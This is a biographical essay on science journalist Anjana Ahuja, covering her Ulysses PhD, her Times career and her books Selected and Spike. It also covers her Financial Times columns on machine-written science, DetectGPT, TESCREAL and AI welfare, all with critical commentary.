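# Anjana Ahuja: from a space physics PhD to science commentator at the Financial Times

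## Physics training and The Times, to 2010

Anjana Ahuja is a British science journalist who earned a doctorate in space physics at Imperial College London, worked for The Times, and now writes for the Financial Times. Her title there is "Science Commentator", and the paper describes her column as weekly opinion on developments in science, health and technology. She is a contributing writer, which usually means a regular author who is not on a newspaper's staff.

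A science reporter on the news pages has to establish what researchers found, or what a minister decided, and report the views of people who disagree about it, without giving an opinion. A commentator uses the same papers and interviews but must also give a judgement. Ahuja's column of 12 March 2025, for example, ran under the headline "It is time to abolish daylight saving". A news story could have reported who wants abolition and what sleep researchers think of it, but it could not itself have called for abolition.

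Both kinds of writer must get their facts right. Ahuja told The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper at Oxford, that she corrects factual errors because the Financial Times is a paper of record (*In conversation Anjana Ahuja on three decades of science journalism*). If readers dislike an opinion, she lets it stand, because the paper has labelled it as opinion. Fact and opinion are probably harder to separate in practice than that suggests, since a columnist also chooses which facts to present and in what order. Before she publishes, Ahuja imagines what her worst critic would say and prepares an answer.

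Ahuja picks subjects with the paper's readers in mind. She wants a story to be new, to matter in more than one country and to leave the reader having gained something. As a rougher test, she considers whether she wants to tell her family about it at once. Whatever the science, she usually opens with something startling, introduces the facts gradually, avoids jargon and ends with something for the reader to take away. This is closer to storytelling than to a standard news report, which puts the most important facts first so that a reader can stop anywhere.

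Ahuja's change of mind about a sugar tax shows how much of such a column is fact and how much is values. Years ago she wrote against the tax. She told The Oxford Blue that she had approached it as a libertarian who disliked being told what to eat, and that she would now probably support it. She said this was because she better understood ultra-processed food and the "commercial determinants of health", the ways in which companies' products and selling practices affect how well people live. She added that many people lack the fresh food, steady income or time that she has. She had revised her view of how free most shoppers are, without citing a new trial of sugar taxes, and a careful news report on the tax might have needed no revision.

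### The doctorate and Ulysses

Ahuja attended a comprehensive school in Essex and studied physics at Imperial before taking her PhD, according to *Anjana Ahuja*, a profile by Speakers for Schools, a charity that sends speakers into state schools. Her doctoral work used magnetic field data from Ulysses, a spacecraft that the European Space Agency (ESA) and NASA flew to study the Sun from above and below.

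Before Ulysses, nearly everything physicists had measured in the space around the Sun came from one thin slice of it. The planets travel in almost the same flat plane, the ecliptic, which lies only about 7 degrees from the Sun's equator, and spacecraft had kept close to that plane too. The result, according to Windows to the Universe, an educational website, was a limited, two-dimensional view of the heliosphere, the vast bubble that the solar wind fills. (The solar wind is the thin, electrically charged gas that streams off the Sun in all directions.)

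A probe launched from the Earth keeps the Earth's speed around the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second. To pass over the Sun's poles, it must lose most of that speed and gain a comparable amount at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit. No rocket of the time could supply anything close to that change, so the mission's planners used Jupiter's gravity. The space shuttle Discovery carried Ulysses up in October 1990, and in February 1992 the probe passed close to Jupiter, which swung its path southwards out of that plane and into an orbit tilted at about 80 degrees. Each orbit took a little over six years.

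Imperial's part in the mission was the magnetometer, which recorded the strength and direction of the magnetic field along the way. André Balogh of Imperial led the investigation. *The magnetic field investigation on the Ulysses mission* (Balogh, Beek and colleagues, 1992) describes the instrument and its first results. Five of the paper's eight authors worked at Imperial's Blackett Laboratory and three at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Ahuja is not among them, which is consistent with her having worked on the data rather than the hardware.

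The instrument had two sensors that worked on different principles. In a fluxgate magnetometer, an alternating current drives a small magnetic core to its limit in one direction and then the other. An outside field makes the two halves of the cycle unequal, and the size of the difference gives the field's strength. In a vector helium magnetometer, light passes through a cell of helium gas, which absorbs an amount that depends on the angle between the light and the field. ESA's *Instruments* page gives the pair's range as 0.01 to 44,000 nanotesla. The Earth's field at the ground is some tens of thousands of nanotesla, and the field in the solar wind near the Earth is about five.

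The solar wind drags the Sun's magnetic field outwards. Because the Sun rotates, the field lines wind into a spiral, like the jets from a rotating lawn sprinkler, and by the time they reach the Earth they lie at roughly 45 degrees to the line from the Sun. Over the poles, where the surface barely moves as the Sun rotates, the lines should be much straighter. Physicists therefore split each reading into components. The radial component, B_r, which points directly away from the Sun, is the simplest to compare between places. It weakens with the square of the distance r from the Sun, so multiplying it by r² removes the effect of distance and leaves any effect of latitude.

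Ulysses found that the radial component of the magnetic field did not vary with latitude in either hemisphere, Europhysics News (1996) reported. There had been good reason to expect it to strengthen towards the poles. When the Sun is quiet, its surface field looks roughly like that of a bar magnet, whose radial component grows with latitude λ as sin λ, from zero at the equator to half strength at 30 degrees and full strength at the pole. If the solar wind simply carried that pattern outwards, Ulysses would have measured the same increase. The usual explanation is that the crowded field lines near the poles push against those around them close to the Sun, and spread until the pressure evens out. The finding meant that a spacecraft near the Earth could estimate the Sun's total outgoing magnetic flux without travelling to the poles.

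Ulysses also mapped the solar wind during its fast sweep between the Sun's poles in 1994 and 1995. It detected slow and medium-speed wind only between 22 degrees south and 21 degrees north, and only fast wind farther north.

Ahuja's PhD dates from 1994, so she can have seen little of this as a student. The probe first passed beneath the south pole that year and made its first northern pass in 1995. Her data must have come largely from the outward journey, the Jupiter encounter and the journey south. On that first southern pass, with solar activity low, the Imperial magnetometer found magnetic fields pointing in only one direction, according to Imperial College London's *News Archive*. Ahuja was a journalist by the time the probe returned in November 2000, at 80.2 degrees south and 2.2 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Sun was then close to the peak of its eleven-year cycle, and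 its field was in the middle of a reversal that takes at least several months.

### From City University to The Times

Ahuja told The Oxford Blue that she knew no journalists when she was growing up. After her doctorate she retrained at City University in London, according to the Financial Times. Speakers for Schools places this before her start at The Times, which hired her as a graduate trainee. A start in about 1994 or soon after also fits the thirty-odd years in journalism that The Oxford Blue credits to her.

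The year she left is less certain. In *The Science Of Storytelling*, a short profile on a personal blog, Adebayo Wisdom writes that Ahuja spent sixteen years at the paper. Counting from 1994, she would have left in 2010, the year her first book appeared. That date is plausible but best treated as approximate, because the profile gives no source for the sixteen years.

Penguin Random House's *Anjana Ahuja*, an author's note from her years at The Times, describes her as a feature writer with a weekly science column. Features are long reported articles that rely on interviews and scenes and have room for several points of view, whereas her column, Science Notebook, was short and ranged over science, medicine and technology. In The Times she also first covered the work of Mark van Vugt, the psychologist with whom she later wrote a book on leadership.

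Ahuja spoke out against pseudoscience, meaning claims that borrow the language of science but avoid its tests. She was also willing to defend fringe research when the people doing it had tested their ideas properly. These positions are consistent if ideas deserve a hearing based on how well they are tested rather than how respectable they are. A well-run trial of an unlikely therapy is still science, even if the result is negative, as it probably will be. However, a newspaper columnist's sympathetic article about an unlikely idea can lead readers to overestimate its chances, even when the experiment is sound.

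By 2007 Ahuja had also argued publicly for open access, the principle that anyone should be able to read published research without paying for a journal subscription. Open access matters to journalists because a reporter who cannot read a paper has to rely on the press release, which comes from the people with the most reason to make the result sound important.

Press releases became more important during Ahuja's years at The Times. She told The Oxford Blue that science reporting has become more professional since she began, citing the strong press offices of universities and journals, courses in science communication, and the Science Media Centre, a London body opened in 2002 that puts journalists in touch with researchers. But she also said that people now agree less about basic facts, and that ten years earlier most people had agreed on the basics about vaccines. That may be true of the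 mid-2010s, but it does not describe her time at The Times. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Much of the British press covered the idea sympathetically for years, and uptake of the vaccine in England fell to about 80 per cent before it recovered. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010.

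Ahuja won the 1998 EMMA award for best print journalism, a prize for work in Britain's multicultural media, and the Association of British Science Writers twice nominated her articles for its awards. Outside the paper, she ran a lecture series at the Royal Institution between 1998 and 2002 to present young scientists' research to the public. She also judged the Aventis Prizes for popular science books and served on Royal Society and British Council committees on public awareness of science.

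## Two books and the move to the Financial Times, 2010 to 2022

Ahuja wrote her first book with the psychologist Mark van Vugt about his work on why people lead and follow, which she had already covered in The Times. Profile Books published *Selected: Why Some People Lead, Why Others Follow, and Why It Matters* in August 2010, and HarperCollins published it in the United States as *Naturally Selected*.

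Van Vugt and Ahuja ask what makes a good leader, as most writers on leadership do, but they also ask why anybody follows one. Their answer, evolutionary leadership theory, is that leading and following evolved because they helped groups to coordinate.

### The argument of Selected

*Leadership, Followership, and Evolution* (Van Vugt, Hogan and Kaiser, 2008) set out the academic version of the theory two years before the book. It starts from the small nomadic bands in which people lived for most of human history. A band had to agree where to look for food and water, stop quarrels from spreading, and hold off its rivals. Anyone who walked to a waterhole alone risked meeting a predator, even if it was the right waterhole. Staying together often mattered more than where the band went, and a quick way to stay together was for one person to set off and the rest to follow.

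The 2008 article turns this into a game for two people, Pat and Jamie, who are both thirsty and must travel together for safety. Pat knows the way to waterhole A, but Jamie prefers B, which is closer to family. The table shows the payoffs in units of reproductive success, with Pat's first.

| | Jamie goes to A | Jamie goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat goes to A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

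Once Pat and Jamie are both heading for the same waterhole, neither can gain by switching alone, so "both to A" and "both to B" are equilibria. But they prefer different waterholes. When players choose at the same time, most pairs fail to coordinate because each person tries to lead.

Suppose Pat and Jamie each go to their own favourite waterhole three times in four. Pat then expects 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from choosing A and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from choosing B, so Pat has no reason to change, and neither does Jamie. They end up at the same waterhole only three times in eight, and each averages 0.75. Now let Pat set off first, where Jamie can see. Jamie gets 1 by following and 0 by refusing, so Jamie follows and Pat gets 3. Jamie would rather have led, but still does better than the 0.75 each averaged when both tried to lead.

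In the slides for Van Vugt's lecture on *Selected*, the leader's payoff is 9 instead of 3. By the same reasoning, each player now chooses their preferred waterhole nine times in ten, and they meet only 18 per cent of the time. This fits a finding, mentioned in a footnote by Van Vugt and colleagues, that pairs take longer to coordinate when the payoffs are more unequal. The slides also include a version in which both players get 1 at either waterhole, so neither minds who leads and whoever moves first decides where they both go.

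If our ancestors faced problems like the one in the game over many generations, people inclined to take the initiative, or to follow someone who had, would have left more descendants than people who did neither. The same person might lead a hunt and follow in a fight, so the theory does not require born leaders and born followers. Alternatively, a population might hold a mixture of inherited types, with would-be leaders doing worse as they became more common because they would keep clashing with each other. Either way, leadership should tend to go to those who move first. Van Vugt and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found extraversion, especially its ambitious side, to be the personality trait most closely tied to leadership.

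The theory still has trouble explaining why people follow, because natural selection depends on how well an individual does compared with others, and Jamie has ended up with a third of what Pat has. The 2008 article suggests that followers may be making the best of a bad position, learning how to lead later, or bargaining together for a better share. It also suggests that well-led groups may have outcompeted badly led ones, so that followers in the well-led groups did better than most people in the others. This last idea relies on selection between groups, and biologists dispute how important that was in human evolution. Van Vugt (2006), in *Evolutionary Origins of Leadership and Followership*, had called its role in the evolution of leadership debatable.

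The theory's last step is the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that instincts suited to small ancestral groups misfire in large modern organisations. Van Vugt and colleagues divide the history of leadership into four stages. Before humans, animals followed whoever moved first or was strongest. Then, for roughly 2.5 million years, humans and their forebears lived in bands in which the best hunter or warrior had influence but little power to command. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, the "Big Man" at a council of war was supposed to draw out everyone's opinion before the clan decided. Chiefs and kings arrived with farming, about 13,000 years ago, and managers and heads of state with industry, about 250 years ago. On these dates, farming began so recently that the years since make up only about half of one per cent of the time since those bands first formed. The theory's supporters consider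 that too short for our instincts to have adapted.

Followers in a band could ignore, mock or desert an overbearing leader, but company staff have little say over their boss, who is chosen by senior managers. Van Vugt and colleagues link this to surveys in which 60 to 70 per cent of employees named their immediate boss as the most stressful part of the job, and to American chief executives' pay, which then averaged 179 times that of workers. The book extends the idea, arguing that middle managers have a hard job because ancestral tribes had no such role, and that voters like tall, strong-jawed candidates because height and strength were useful in a leader on the savannah.

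### The evidence and the reviewers

Some of the studies behind the book are experiments on how people today respond to leaders. *Autocratic leadership in social dilemmas* (Van Vugt, Jepson and colleagues, 2003) reports two of them, run with small groups. Members faced a dilemma in which each person gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. The leader was autocratic, democratic or laissez-faire, and members could leave and take their resources elsewhere. They left more often under autocratic leaders, about four times as often as under democratic ones according to the 2008 article. They left because of how the autocrat made decisions, rather than how much each member received.

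In another experiment in the slides, people chose a leader for an invented country, Taminia, from two faces, one more masculine and one more feminine. They preferred the masculine face when Taminia was at war with its neighbour Robania, and the feminine one when there was a peace to preserve.

Both results fit the theory, but neither shows where the preferences came from. Someone who grew up in a democracy may have learned at home and at school to dislike taking orders. People could learn from films and history books to picture a wartime leader as a man with a heavy jaw.

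A third study is harder to reconcile with the waterhole game. Gillet, Cartwright and van Vugt (2010) had groups of four play two coordination games for real money. Leaders earned less on average than followers, and cooperative people chose to lead more often than selfish ones. The researchers took this as support for the evolutionary idea that leadership is a service to the group. Yet in the waterhole game Pat, the leader, earns three times as much as Jamie. Whether leaders earn more than followers may well depend on the situation, but unless the theory specifies in advance which result to expect, either can be taken as support for it.

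The social psychologist Glynis Breakwell (2011) objected more broadly in *Selected*, a review for Times Higher Education, that the mismatch hypothesis "cannot be tested in any meaningful sense", because researchers can find out what people value in leaders today but not what they valued in prehistory. She also thought the book's picture of ancestral life somewhat rosy. She admitted that she had disliked evolutionary social psychology before she opened the book, which engaged her but did not change her mind.

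Van Vugt and his colleagues had anticipated the objection. In their 2008 article, they concede that a history of leadership like theirs always risks being a "just-so story", because its key assumptions are difficult to verify. They reply that separate kinds of evidence support their account: living hunter-gatherers resist domineering leaders, other social species follow first movers, and laboratory groups quickly produce leaders. This evidence makes the account more plausible, but not testable in Breakwell's sense. Hunter-gatherers alive today have histories of their own, and a baboon troop that follows an old male shows only that following can evolve, which few people doubt.

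Parts of the theory can still be tested against a rival. Some biologists hold that leadership is a by-product of dominance, and that the weak follow the strong because they have no choice. If so, dominant people should usually lead. Van Vugt reviewed the psychological literature in 2006 and found no link between leadership and dominance, though leaders did tend to show initiative, intelligence, competence and generosity. Gillet and colleagues also found no link with dominance. These results count against the rival, at least for the kinds of groups psychologists study. They do not show that selection shaped leadership as the first theory proposes, and Van Vugt acknowledged that other theories could yield some of the same predictions. Price and van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, still described the science of how the mind is adapted to lead and follow as in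 its early stages.

Other reviewers were divided over the book. City AM's *The secrets of leadership from the savannah* rated it far above most management books but called the evolutionary argument "a bit dodgy". The reviewer asked why high earners have fewer children if high pay signals status and status brings more children. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the theory's idea of mismatch is that instincts that were once useful may no longer be. City AM also cited Angela Merkel and Hu Jintao as leaders without lantern jaws, but two exceptions don't disprove a general tendency.

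Bruce Gibb (2011), in *Book Review*, doubted that the theory was as new as its authors claimed, since Antony Jay had traced office life to tribal roots in *Corporation Man* in 1971, but admired the way they fitted ten competing theories of leadership into one framework. *Power walk leaves others in its wake* (2011), a review in the teachers' magazine Tes, gave the book nine out of ten and particularly praised its attention to followers. The practical advice includes keeping working groups small, sharing out leadership and narrowing pay gaps. *Selected*, a page from the literary agency Science Factory, quotes a line from *Nature* that the suggestions are "worth taking seriously". Much of that advice could be sound even if the book's account of prehistory were wrong.

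The theory is clearly Van Vugt's, since he and other psychologists had published its main elements before the book appeared. Ahuja brought a feature writer's experience. Reviews and publishers' notes do not record who drafted which chapters. The Irish Times' *Leadership book suffers from power struggle between its two authors* guessed at the division from the prose, complaining that the scientist had "won out" over the storyteller and left the reader with a lecture. But Breakwell and Tes both found the prose accessible, and Van Vugt and Ahuja had said they wanted a book that was neither dry nor humourless.

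### Freelance work and the column

After leaving The Times, Ahuja freelanced. Prospect, a monthly magazine of politics and ideas, lists 68 pieces under her name. Eight of the first ten on the list are guides to science exhibitions, with titles such as "Science hits the seaside". Writing these guides was different from arguing a case in a column, but it continued the interest in bringing science to the public that she had shown in her Royal Institution lecture series.

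Three other items from this period are harder to confirm: an anthology called *Light Reading* (2012), an honorary fellowship of the British Science Association (2012) and an award as Best Science Commentator (2013). Her Financial Times author page mentions none of them, and the only books it lists are *Selected* and *Spike*, her second.

The same page gives no year for the start of her column. She had it by July 2021, when *Spike* came out with an author's note, carried by booksellers, that calls her the paper's science columnist. She had probably been writing for the Financial Times for several years by then. In 2022 the Royal Society still described her as a freelance writer as well as the paper's science columnist.

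### Reporting the pandemic

Chinese officials disclosed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Ahuja was among the first journalists to cover the outbreak, in early January 2020, according to the European Scientific Working group on Influenza. Early coverage involved much guesswork because nobody outside China could yet say how easily the disease spread between people.

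Researchers were soon posting thousands of preprints, papers that other scientists had not yet reviewed, faster than anyone could check them. Ahuja told The Oxford Blue that she had to judge which ones to pursue while readers feared for their families and jobs. Her policy was to tell readers when her understanding might change. That is hard for a columnist, who has to reach a judgement even when the evidence may be out of date within a month.

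During the pandemic, Ahuja wrote about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In an ordinary vaccine trial, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a dummy injection, and researchers wait for enough of them to fall ill in the course of daily life. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and much less waiting, because researchers give every volunteer the virus on a known day. But it exposes healthy people to a disease that, in 2020, doctors could not reliably cure.

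Ahuja told the student paper that such trials raise the questions of whether to pay volunteers and whether payment exploits them, but that "the rules change during a pandemic". A large fee might tempt poor people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, but without a fee, volunteers would get nothing for taking it. The case for hurrying was also weaker by early 2021, when Imperial College London and its partners infected the first volunteers with the coronavirus, because ordinary trials had already produced working vaccines.

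Ahuja says that her two most important conversations of early Covid were with people who were not scientists. In one, a Sainsbury's supermarket worker said she would not send her children to school because Eton had closed, and if school was unsafe for Eton's boys, it was unsafe for her children too. Ahuja realised then that school attendance would become a major issue. Persistent absence from schools in England roughly doubled between the last full year before the pandemic and 2022–23, though fear of infection was only one of several causes.

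The other conversation was with someone who feared that ethnic minorities would become guinea pigs for the vaccine. There was precedent for the fear in the Tuskegee study of 1932 to 1972, in which American government doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in order to observe the disease. Reluctance to take the Covid vaccine later proved more common in some of Britain's minority communities. A trial that establishes that a vaccine works does not show who will refuse it, or why. Two conversations are not a survey, and Ahuja treats them as having pointed her to questions worth asking.

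### Spike

*Spike: The Virus vs. The People* was published in July 2021 and credited to Jeremy Farrar "with" Anjana Ahuja. As the credit suggests, the book tells Farrar's story. He was then director of the Wellcome Trust, a large charity that funds medical research, and a member of SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies. He was also one of the first people outside China to hear of Covid-19. According to the Royal Society, the book also draws on interviews with other leading scientists and political figures.

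The book mainly criticises the government's claim to have "followed the science". Scientists on SAGE could estimate how infections would grow under different restrictions, but ministers had to decide when to act and how much economic and social damage to accept to prevent those infections. Attributing such decisions to the science hides who made them. Farrar and Ahuja argue that ministers repeatedly acted too late, and sometimes against the advice they had.

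The clearest example is from 21 September 2020, when SAGE put a short national lockdown, or "circuit breaker", on a list of measures for ministers to consider immediately. The government chose milder restrictions, and England did not lock down again until 5 November. Infections that double every two weeks grow eightfold in six weeks, so a late lockdown must usually last longer to bring them back to the same level. Farrar also opposed the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, whose signatories wanted to protect the vulnerable while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity. One of his objections was that nobody had shown how to keep the two groups apart.

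Reviewers mostly liked the book. Gaby Hinsliff of *The Guardian* found it "as gripping as a thriller" and praised its candour about scientists' mistakes and its stories of chaos in Downing Street (reproduced in LoveReading's *Spike Synopsis*). That candour matters because Farrar was assessing decisions he had advised on. *Book review spike the virus vs the people*, on BJGP Life, a site for general practitioners, drew the lesson that more pandemics are inevitable.

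Profile Books, in *Spike (Paperback)*, calls the book a top-five Sunday Times bestseller. The Times, Ahuja's former newspaper, named it science book of the year. In 2022 it made the shortlists for the Orwell Prize for Political Writing and the Royal Society Science Book Prize but won neither. A paperback edition that year added a chapter on the pandemic's first two years. In May 2025, Oxford University's podcast *A Good Science Read* (2025) paired the book with Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*.

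In *Martin McKee on “Spike”* (2021), Martin McKee, a public health professor and persistent critic of the government's response, valued the book chiefly as testimony. Boris Johnson had promised a public inquiry but delayed it, and McKee expected its findings by the end of the decade at best. Until then, the public would have to rely on witnesses such as Farrar, who was close to ministers' decision-making even if he was not always in the room. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published her report on those decisions in November 2025 and summed up the response as "too little, too late".

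## How AI entered the column, up to 2024

Ahuja may have written about AI in the Financial Times before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since she already had the column and technology was part of her brief. The earliest piece on it that appears to be hers is *Generative AI is sowing the seeds of doubt in serious science*, from late February 2023. The paper's Chinese site doesn't name the author and says only "The writer is a science commentator". That is Ahuja's title, and the same line appears above a May 2023 column that is certainly hers, so she very probably wrote the February piece too.

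A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It produces text by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT was a version of one such model, GPT-3. Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden (2023) say in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that ChatGPT became famous because it was free and easy to use. It had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to the UBS analysts Ahuja cites.

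### Machine-written science

Ahuja complains that chatbots produce text that sounds right whether or not it is, while researchers build on papers they have to take partly on trust. She blames the errors on misinformation in the material chatbots draw on, but that is only part of the cause. ChatGPT at the time did not look anything up when it answered, and a model trained entirely on true sentences could still invent a reference, because a made-up title attached to a real professor looks much like a genuine one. If anything, this strengthens her case, since cleaning up the data would not be enough to prevent the errors.

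Much of the column is about telling machine text from human text. OpenAI was working on a watermark, a hidden pattern in the wording that software could recognise. It was also working on a classifier, a program trained on examples of both kinds of writing. Eric Mitchell, a graduate student at Stanford, thought a classifier would need a lot of training data. He and his colleagues developed DetectGPT, which needs no training of its own because it uses the language model to examine the text.

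Ahuja describes the method as asking a chatbot how much it "likes" a passage. The "liking" is a probability. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and adding up the logarithms of those probabilities gives a score for the whole passage x, written log p(x). DetectGPT calculates that score, makes slightly reworded copies of the passage, x′, scores them too, and compares:

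d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

A model mostly picks words to which it gives a high probability, so almost any change to its own text lowers the score, and d is large. People choose words for other reasons, so rewording a human passage sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it. These changes partly cancel, and d stays small. Suppose a passage scores −100. If the reworded copies average −112, d is 12 and a machine probably wrote the passage. If they average −101, d is 1 and a person probably wrote it.

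In early tests, Ahuja reported, the method told the two apart 95 per cent of the time. She added that the results had not yet been peer reviewed, that the method worked better on some models than on others, and that a person could evade it by editing the machine's text. She does not mention that even an accurate detector can wrongly accuse many students when few essays are machine-written. If a teacher has 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on each kind will flag about 48 of the machine essays and about 48 of the 950 human ones, so half the students it accuses will be innocent. Because a single accuracy figure does not show this, researchers who study detectors look at missed machine text and wrongly flagged human text separately, as Jabarian and Imas (2025) do in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

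Ahuja's example of what could go wrong is Galactica, a text generator for science that Meta launched two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew after three days. Its output included a history of bears in space. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems tried it on his own research field and got bogus papers under the names of real researchers. He called it dangerous because the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Black's result is more worrying than the bears because a plausible paper under a real name could easily get past a tired reviewer.

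A handful of real papers had by then listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The journal *Science* banned generated text outright, while *Nature* allowed it if the authors declared it, though not as a co-author. But Ahuja was at least as worried about what people read outside journals. Anyone so inclined could use a chatbot to turn out pseudoscience about vaccines or global warming, complete with citations, and post it online. Developers would then gather it up as training data, and the next models would produce more of the same. The "merchants of doubt", she concludes, must be rubbing their hands. (Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used that phrase as the title of their book about scientists who cast doubt on the evidence on smoking and climate change.)

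She gives no evidence that this loop had started, and developers can filter what they train on, so it is best read as a warning. There is more evidence for her fear about the scientific literature. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) describes large amounts of partly or wholly false text, figures and citations in research, most of it very hard to detect. Journals have moved towards *Nature*'s rule. *Science* dropped its outright ban in late 2023, and *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI* reports that publishers now widely refuse to accept AI as an author because it cannot be accountable for the work. Opinion pages have the same problem. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported that the Financial Times added a note to a guest column after readers asked whether AI had written it, and conceded that the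 writer had used AI to shorten it.

### TESCREAL and the charge of distraction

On 10 May 2023, about ten weeks after writing about what chatbots produce, Ahuja wrote about the people who fund them in *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*. That March, Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, was suddenly in the news. Ahuja argues that the beliefs of some tech figures explain why they would rather the public worried about existential risk than about faults in today's systems, such as algorithmic bias.

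The beliefs are known by the acronym TESCREAL. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it for seven overlapping philosophies. Ozy Brennan defines several of them differently in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a rebuttal in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

| | Ahuja's column | Brennan's essay |
|---|---|---|
| **Transhumanism** | Enhancing humans by technology and biology | Developing and using enhancements, from very long lives to new senses |
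| **Extropianism** | Science will bring indefinite lifespans | Settling space and creating or becoming many kinds of posthuman mind |
| **Singularitarianism** | Artificial superintelligence will eventually surpass human intelligence | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| **Cosmism** | Curing death and spreading into the cosmos | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| **Rationalism** | Reason should be humanity's supreme guide | A community that tries to improve people's decisions and beliefs |
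| **Effective altruism** | A movement that calculates how to benefit others most | A community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world |
| **Longtermism** | A radical utilitarianism with duties to future people, even at the expense of the living | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

The difference over longtermism matters most. Ahuja's definition requires a longtermist to accept that living people may have to lose out, while Brennan's almost includes anyone who would pay more for petrol today to keep an island above water in a century.

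Ahuja draws partly on a draft paper by Gebru and Torres, which the journal *First Monday* later published in 2024. They wrote that the race towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had produced systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and they compared its rhetoric to that of twentieth-century eugenicists. They also argued that nobody should build a system meant for every purpose, because nobody can properly test its safety. Torres told Ahuja by email that the bundle rests on a vision of immortal "posthumans" who colonise the universe and create trillions of "digital people".

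The rest of the evidence concerns people's beliefs and funding. Musk had expressed sympathy for longtermism and owned Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had backed anti-ageing research and a rival to Neuralink. Both men had put money into OpenAI. Nick Bostrom, a longtermist philosopher, ran an Oxford institute that took money from Musk and worked closely with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

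Ahuja concludes that talk of apocalypse makes the builders of AI look like humanity's guardians and their chosen course look inevitable. Meanwhile, she writes, biased algorithms are pushing black patients down the list for some medical procedures, and generative AI is spreading misinformation and threatening jobs. At around the same time, Gebru argued more bluntly that talk of language models thinking for themselves credits the tool with agency that belongs to the people building it, and absolves them of responsibility (Pringle, 2023).

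The links between Musk, Thiel and Bostrom show that some rich and influential people share interests, but not that anyone warns of extinction in order to change the subject. A warning can also be correct even if the person giving it has something to gain. Ahuja offers no evidence that ministers, newspapers or funders paid less attention to bias as they paid more to extinction, which she would need to support her claim about distraction. Her case for examining the beliefs of people with this much power is still sound, and it does not depend on that claim.

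Brennan's essay is aimed at Torres, though it counts the Financial Times among the publications that had endorsed the idea. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) also lists the newspaper among those that had used or investigated the word. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to end in human extinction, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. But both take it for granted that human minds are not special and that AI will do much to decide the future, much as Democrats and Republicans both take elections for granted.

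Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share a few such assumptions as followers of a single creed, even though an effective altruist may well worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. That objection applies to Ahuja too. Her "pro-AGI crowd" includes people who are trying to prevent AGI, and she quotes Gebru and Torres's demand that nobody build it, which is close to Yudkowsky's.

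Brennan answers the charge that longtermists would sacrifice the living to the unborn by arguing that they rarely act on their more alarming thought experiments, and that large effective altruist funders spread their money between present and future people. People who fear advanced AI also tend to expect it within decades, and someone who believes it might kill everybody in 30 years has reason to worry without counting future people. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is, and the rebuttal is persuasive on this point. It is weaker against Ahuja's suspicion of the companies, because the sincerity of effective altruists does little to explain why a chief executive might prefer to discuss extinction rather than bias. Brennan's closing charge, that Torres rejects technological progress altogether, does not apply to Ahuja, who does not call for abandoning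 it.

### AI welfare

Eighteen months later, Ahuja wrote about a more respectable version of the "digital people" idea in Torres's email. *Should we be fretting over AI’s feelings?*, published on 13 November 2024, is about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests or feelings that matter morally. The AI company Anthropic had appointed a researcher to work on AI welfare that September. The week before the column, the think-tank Eleos AI and academics including the philosophers David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch had published a report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

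*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* saw a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems would soon be conscious, or able to act on aims of their own to a degree that matters morally. It did not predict that this would happen, but argued that people do not know and have been wrong about other minds before. Ignorance about animals' moral status helped make factory farming possible, and British law began to protect crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient animals only in 2022, with the help of Birch's work. Intuition is a poor guide because people see human traits where there are none and deny them where they exist. The report called on companies to take the matter seriously, scientists to look for ways of investigating AI consciousness, as they do with animals, and governments to start thinking about it, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

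Ahuja admits that the idea seems outlandish but thinks it exposes a paradox. Companies are racing to build more intelligent and humanlike machines while worrying that they will become too intelligent and too humanlike. This may be less of a paradox than she suggests. A company can fear the outcome and still race because it expects a rival to get there first, and it can want a more capable machine without wanting one that feels. But her point holds for a chatbot's human manner, which the company chooses. She finds it remarkable that outsiders have so little oversight of where this is going.

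Ahuja sought a sceptical view from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who thinks the sense of self is bound up with biology and is more than computation. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely but not impossible. He told her that if he is wrong, the result could be suffering "at industrial scale", so nobody should try to build conscious AI.

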